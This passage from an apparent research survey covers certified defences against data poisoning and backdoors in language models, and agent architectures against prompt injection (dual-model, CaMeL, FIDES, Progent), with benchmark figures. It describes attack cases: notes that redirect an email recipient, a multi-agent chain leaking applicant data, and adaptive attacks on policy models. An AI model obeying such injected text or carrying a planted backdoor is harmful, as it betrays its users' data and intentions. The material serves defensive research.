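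Mixture-of-experts models are more visibly redundant, because many of their sub-networks, called experts, can do similar work. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one of the experts selected for a token with the next candidate. The combined output stayed very similar when the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, at 0.949 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The top-ranked expert was harder to replace.

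But the model doesn't make this substitution when an expert is damaged. The router keeps sending tokens there, and the layer adds up the results:

output = g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …

The router's shares g add up to 1, but nothing limits the size of an expert's output E, so one damaged expert can outweigh all the others. Attackers can also target the router, as Lin and colleagues did to make answers run too long. None of this evidence suggests that merely splitting a model into experts protects it.

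Redundancy gives firmer protection when each part has limited influence on the output. Engineers sometimes run three copies of a circuit and take the majority result, so one faulty copy can't change the outcome. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider this too expensive for large-scale use. It also wouldn't help against poisoned data unless the copies learned from different data, since otherwise all three would learn the same planted behaviour.

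### Letting many models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one classifier on each and returns the answer with the most votes. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any other. The method also fixes the order of the examples and the random seed, so retraining a classifier on unchanged data gives exactly the same result.

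One inserted or removed example therefore affects one part, one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after ρ such changes the counts are n₁ − ρ and n₂ + ρ. The leader is certain to win as long as

n₁ − ρ > n₂ + ρ

If the vote is 70 to 30, 19 changes leave at least 51 votes to 49, so the answer stays the same. Twenty changes could produce a tie. The certificate is therefore 19, or 20 if ties go to the original answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so a certificate of 19 covers nine altered examples.

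The proof does not depend on what the poison looks like, so it would hold even for examples that seem harmless until they mix with clean data. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

The strength of the certificate depends on the task. For handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were guaranteed to keep the same classification against more than 500 inserted images. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was nine. Harder tasks need more data per classifier, which leaves fewer classifiers to vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by using each example in several classifiers. Further gains may be small, because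 *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve, and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if the classifiers learn from data as efficiently as possible.

### Why this is hard for language models

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 inserted documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A guarantee against that many would take at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting the experiments' largest corpus, 260 billion tokens, among them would give each model about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, while the model trained on the whole corpus had 13 billion. The 501 models would have about as many weights in total as the original, but each would be far too weak to be a useful assistant.

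Voting is also harder with text than with labels. Models can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote, and a change in one token affects all the later ones.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) partly solves the second problem by having the models vote on each token before any of them continues. It also separates a guarantee that rules out any change to the output from one that rules out only a particular harmful output, which is easier to give. Suppose the votes are again 70 to 30, and the attacker wants a third answer that has no votes. If 34 votes switch from the original answer to the attacker's, the original still leads by 36 to 34, so the certificate against that answer is 34 changes instead of 19.

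The largest test split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the typical request, an attacker would have to insert or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on all the data, so it doesn't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy.

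Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU increased response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate to 163 examples.

Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the best method could guarantee roughly the first eight tokens when one example was changed, but only about one token when nine were changed.

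These certificates are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that one bad example can take over a whole model. Real attacks seem to need many poisoned examples in the same model's training data; 100 documents were not enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Splitting the data among several models leaves each with fewer poisoned examples. Ghitu and Wicker tested an existing attack that poisons 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Their certificates cover far less poison than that, yet voting among 20 models reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, and the highest success rate fell from 49% to 6%. Part of the improvement may come from the vote itself, which evens out random variation in the models' wording. The attack also wasn't designed for a group of voting models, so one that was might do better.

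This work makes certified voting possible for fine-tuning, but it requires training 500 models and doesn't extend to pretraining. All 500 start from the same pretrained model, so if that model already contains a backdoor, they may all inherit it and could all output the attacker's answer.

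## Which agent designs limit what an injected instruction can do?

No current training method reliably stops models from following injected instructions, so some researchers design the rest of the agent to limit the consequences when a model does follow them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, so it shouldn't leak secrets through a link or pass hostile instructions to another agent.

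An agent that lost all its tools as soon as it opened an e-mail would satisfy the principle, but it could not send a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that leave the agent more useful.

### Six patterns

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Every request that the developer didn't foresee |
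| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Changing the plan in response to what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Jobs that don't split into independent pieces |
| Dual model | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads that text but has no tools | Plans that depend on what the text says |
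| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The same, and the model must get the program right in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to details of the request |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and e-mailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, which came from the user. It can still rewrite the message the boss receives.

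A fixed plan also does not prevent harm from the steps it allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant restricted to finding and moving files could still move a confidential file to a public network drive.

Map-reduce gives firmer protection when a task can be split into independent parts. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the agent makes a separate model call for each file, and each call can return only whether that file is an invoice. An injected instruction in one file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but it can't affect the results for the others.

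Context minimisation deals with a different attacker, the user. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words, those words can't influence how the model presents the result.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's language models. They recommend building agents for specific tasks and combining several design patterns.

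### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the dual-model design. Willison, a programmer, had given prompt injection its name the year before. The design has a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without tools, and a controller, which is ordinary software that passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the agent works as follows:

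1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest e-mail.
2. The controller fetches the e-mail, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

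An injected sentence in the e-mail can distort the quarantined model's summary, but that model can't call tools. The sentence never reaches the privileged model, which makes the tool calls. The injected text therefore remains data, much as a flipped bit in Dullien's flat array could only produce a wrong password or secret. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

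Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. The summary might also contain text meant to persuade the user to do something harmful.

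### Sending a document to Bob

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified another weakness in the dual-model design and tried to fix it with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness with a task from the DeepMind paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose an outsider has added a sentence to those notes.

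An ordinary agent reads the notes directly, so the injected sentence could change the recipient or the document, or add a new step such as searching the user's mailbox.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the agent has to find Bob's address in notes that contain an injected instruction. In a dual-model agent, the privileged model plans the steps without seeing the notes, so the instruction can't add a step. But the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the notes, and the instruction can make it return a different address. The agent then follows its original plan and sends the document to a stranger.

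CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, the program for Bob's document would be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send(document, address)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. The notes are untrusted, so the address taken from them is untrusted too. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy. In Willison's example, the message goes out if the address is already on a trusted list, and otherwise the user has to approve it.

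| What the injected sentence could do | Ordinary agent | Dual model | CaMeL with this policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a step, such as a mailbox search | Yes | No | No |
| Send the document to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Only if the user approves the address |
| Send Bob the wrong document | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless another policy forbids it |
| Make the task fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A policy based on the tags could stop Bob from receiving a file he isn't allowed to read, but he could still receive the wrong file if he's allowed to read it.

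CaMeL's fixed program prevents an injected instruction from adding steps, and its policy protects the address. CaMeL therefore offers much weaker protection without policies, although several researchers have tested it that way.

### Labels instead of a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES uses information-flow control: it labels data by its source and enforces rules on where the data may go and what it may influence.

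Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label says whether the source is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file and Bob, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES then checks each tool call against policies such as these:

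- A consequential action may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents.

A policy that stops an agent from sending data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage an injected instruction can do.

With simple labelling, once an agent has read one untrusted e-mail, its whole context is untrusted and it can't take another consequential action. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as the dual-model design does, but only when the text would lower the context's label. The model can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but then the context becomes untrusted.

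In the example of Bob's document, FIDES would store the address found in the notes in a hidden variable. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy could require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. Under that policy, FIDES would not send the document unless the user supplied Bob's address.

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. To add meeting requests to a user's calendar, for example, the agent must check whether an e-mail contains one. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to returning yes or no, so the e-mail contributes only one bit to the agent's next decision, and a policy may allow that much influence. An attacker can still use that bit to cause an unwanted calendar entry, whose details also come from the e-mail.

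The harness stores the labels outside the model, so a stranger's text keeps its untrusted label no matter how well it imitates a message from a manager. This helps against injected data as well as injected commands.

### How many tasks still get done?

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none with them.

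The result of zero comes partly from how they assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but someone defending a real mailbox has no list of the fields attackers will use.

The study reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was already subject to the same policies. Averaged across the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 42% with the policies and 84% without them. So FIDES is a better way to apply the policies, but users would still lose a large share of the tasks they could do before. A stronger model reduced the loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

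CaMeL's results vary even more. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. Without policies, it completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, both figures fell to 37.5%. Banking tasks often ask the agent to act on the contents of a file, which strict policies forbid. With only 16 tasks, the margin of error is large, about 27 percentage points either way for the 37.5% figure.

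The LLMbda researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 65% to 75% of the same tasks with its checks always on. Before any outside data arrives, its privileged model can put an endorsement in the plan, which permits the agent to use a particular untrusted value. Without endorsements, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

AgentDojo may make designs that fix a plan in advance look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, estimate that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. These tasks take about seven steps on average and include useful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They also tested Progent, which limits the agent to the privileges it needs by checking each tool call against rules on permitted tools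 and arguments.

| Defence | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL's policies | AgentDojo, banking only | 67% to 71% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, three settings, small model, under attack | 45% | 27% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, four models | 10% to 60% | 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, four models | 10% to 60% | 3% to 25% |

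No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the AgentDyn benchmark, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks. CaMeL writes its program before the agent has seen any data, so it couldn't handle steps that became necessary later. Progent updates its rules during a task, but it often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and in long tasks it eventually blocked almost every useful action.

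The comparison is somewhat harsh on CaMeL and similar systems, because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. These systems rely on confirmation for the actions their policies can't settle. Even so, a user who had to approve several steps of every task might not find the agent worth using.

### Where the guarantees stop

*The LLMbda Calculus* separates the protection provided by a fixed plan from that provided by data checks. It sorts AgentDojo's banking attacks into 144 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of transactions. A fixed plan should defeat these attacks without any data checks. In the other 47, the plan already contains the actions the attacker needs, so stopping the attack depends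 on the data checks.

CaMeL's fixed plan failed in two runs where it should have been enough protection. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's text to select the branch. The program stayed fixed, as CaMeL requires, but it carried out whatever instructions the file contained. CaMeL was running without policies in both runs.

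The systems also differ in how much anyone has proved about them:

- FIDES guarantees that labelled data won't flow directly to a forbidden place. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls, because Costa and colleagues think that preventing such inferences would block too many tasks.
- CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and *The LLMbda Calculus* describes leaks in its tracking. If a secret condition makes the program change a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value gives away the same secret.
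- Randori's guarantee, which has a computer-checked proof, covers every program in its language, including programs that the model writes while running. An endorsement deliberately relaxes the rules on trust but leaves those on secrecy intact.

Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Information-flow control can prevent this only by refusing the task, and Randori blocked the attack when endorsement was off. CaMeL's developers also encountered this case and consider it outside what their system is meant to stop.

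None of these systems guarantees that the text an agent shows its user is true. A hostile hotel review, for example, can distort a travel recommendation without causing a forbidden tool call.

Protection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no data policies. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and a user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, and the coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and made a new plan, which included an extra e-mail that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

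Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the new channels. The original weakness rarely let attacks through in these tests, but it still broke the guarantee. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

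### Fewer privileges, isolation and approval

Some simpler precautions work with existing kinds of agents. One is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Another is to avoid what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three should stop an attacker from stealing data through an injection. EchoLeak showed that it can be hard to tell in practice whether an agent has all three.

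Restricting an agent's access does not protect what the agent may legitimately use. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies, a booking assistant can open only its own user's calendar. This protects other people's calendars, but an injection in a hotel's description can still make the assistant misuse that user's access.

Choosing the right privileges automatically is difficult too. A defence called Tool Filter has the model select the tools it will need and disables the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, it cut successful injections from 152 to 20. But in AgentDyn, agents with Tool Filter completed only 2% to 8% of the tasks, because it had disabled tools that became necessary later.

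An isolated agent runs its code in a sandbox, where it can't damage the rest of the computer. The sandbox doesn't protect the data the agent needs inside it, so a data-analysis agent could still reveal confidential records in its charts. The agent's work can also cause harm after it leaves the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package without downloading it, so the programmer installs it later.

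Human approval can back up the other defenses, but how much it helps depends on the reviewer's attention, the task and the interface. Willison argued in 2023 that people would soon click "OK" on every request as fast as they could. The 2025 post adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing an outgoing e-mail is reasonable on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss private data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't show.

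User approval probably works best when requests are rare and specific. CaMeL can prompt the user to confirm that a message should go to one unfamiliar address, which the user can check. A programmer who has to approve dozens of technical commands may not understand them all.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most results for these designs come from tests against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that nobody had independently run a comparable test on defences that operate outside the model, and they began one, starting with Progent.

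Progent checks each tool call with ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The researchers' adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to run the agent and write the rules, and repeated the study three times.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
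| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate against Progent stayed low, close to the 0.5% to 4.2% that its developers had reported for their own adaptive attacks. The workspace tasks don't help with the comparison, because the small model didn't follow the injections there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive wording was too mild to redirect the agent, so the low rate may partly reflect a weak attack. They didn't try an automated search for better wording, or an attack that uses only permitted actions. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

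The trial included no other defence, so it doesn't show whether CaMeL or FIDES would withstand an attacker who had studied them. It also doesn't show whether the few attacks that got past Progent exploited bad rules or a failure to enforce good ones.

FORGE is a system that checks an agent's actions against formal policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested it only against fixed attacks and examined every attack that the AgentDojo benchmark scored as successful. In none of them did FORGE allow a call that its policy forbade. Under an information-flow policy, the benchmark scored 69 successes in 4,745 runs. In 23 of these, FORGE had blocked the harmful calls, but the benchmark counted the attempts anyway. The other 46 affected only the agent's text, which FORGE doesn't check. Under a second policy, based on where data came from, the benchmark scored 80 successes.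 Three were hotel bookings that no rule prohibited, so the policy was at fault. Another was a parsing error, and the rest were blocked attempts or changes to text.

### What products use

By late 2026, there was little public evidence that commercial assistants ran the full CaMeL design. Coding agents commonly use simpler controls. *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences*, a July 2026 blog post, argues that OpenAI's Codex CLI already follows CaMeL's approach through its sandbox, approval requests and hooks (programs that run at set points in the agent's work). Codex does limit actions as CaMeL does, but its sandbox and approval requests don't track which text led to an action, so they are closer to Progent than to CaMeL. Choi and colleagues exploited this gap in their attacks on coding agents, including Codex.

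Progent can work as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, without changes to the agent. CaMeL replaces the agent's main loop, which makes it harder to adopt, especially for coding agents that write free-form commands. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, treated a full CaMeL conversion of one such agent as out of scope and instead used a simpler gate that derives its rules from the user's request and doesn't let outside text change them.

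Information-flow control depends on whoever installs it to label data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then refuse many legitimate actions until developers had labelled every source.
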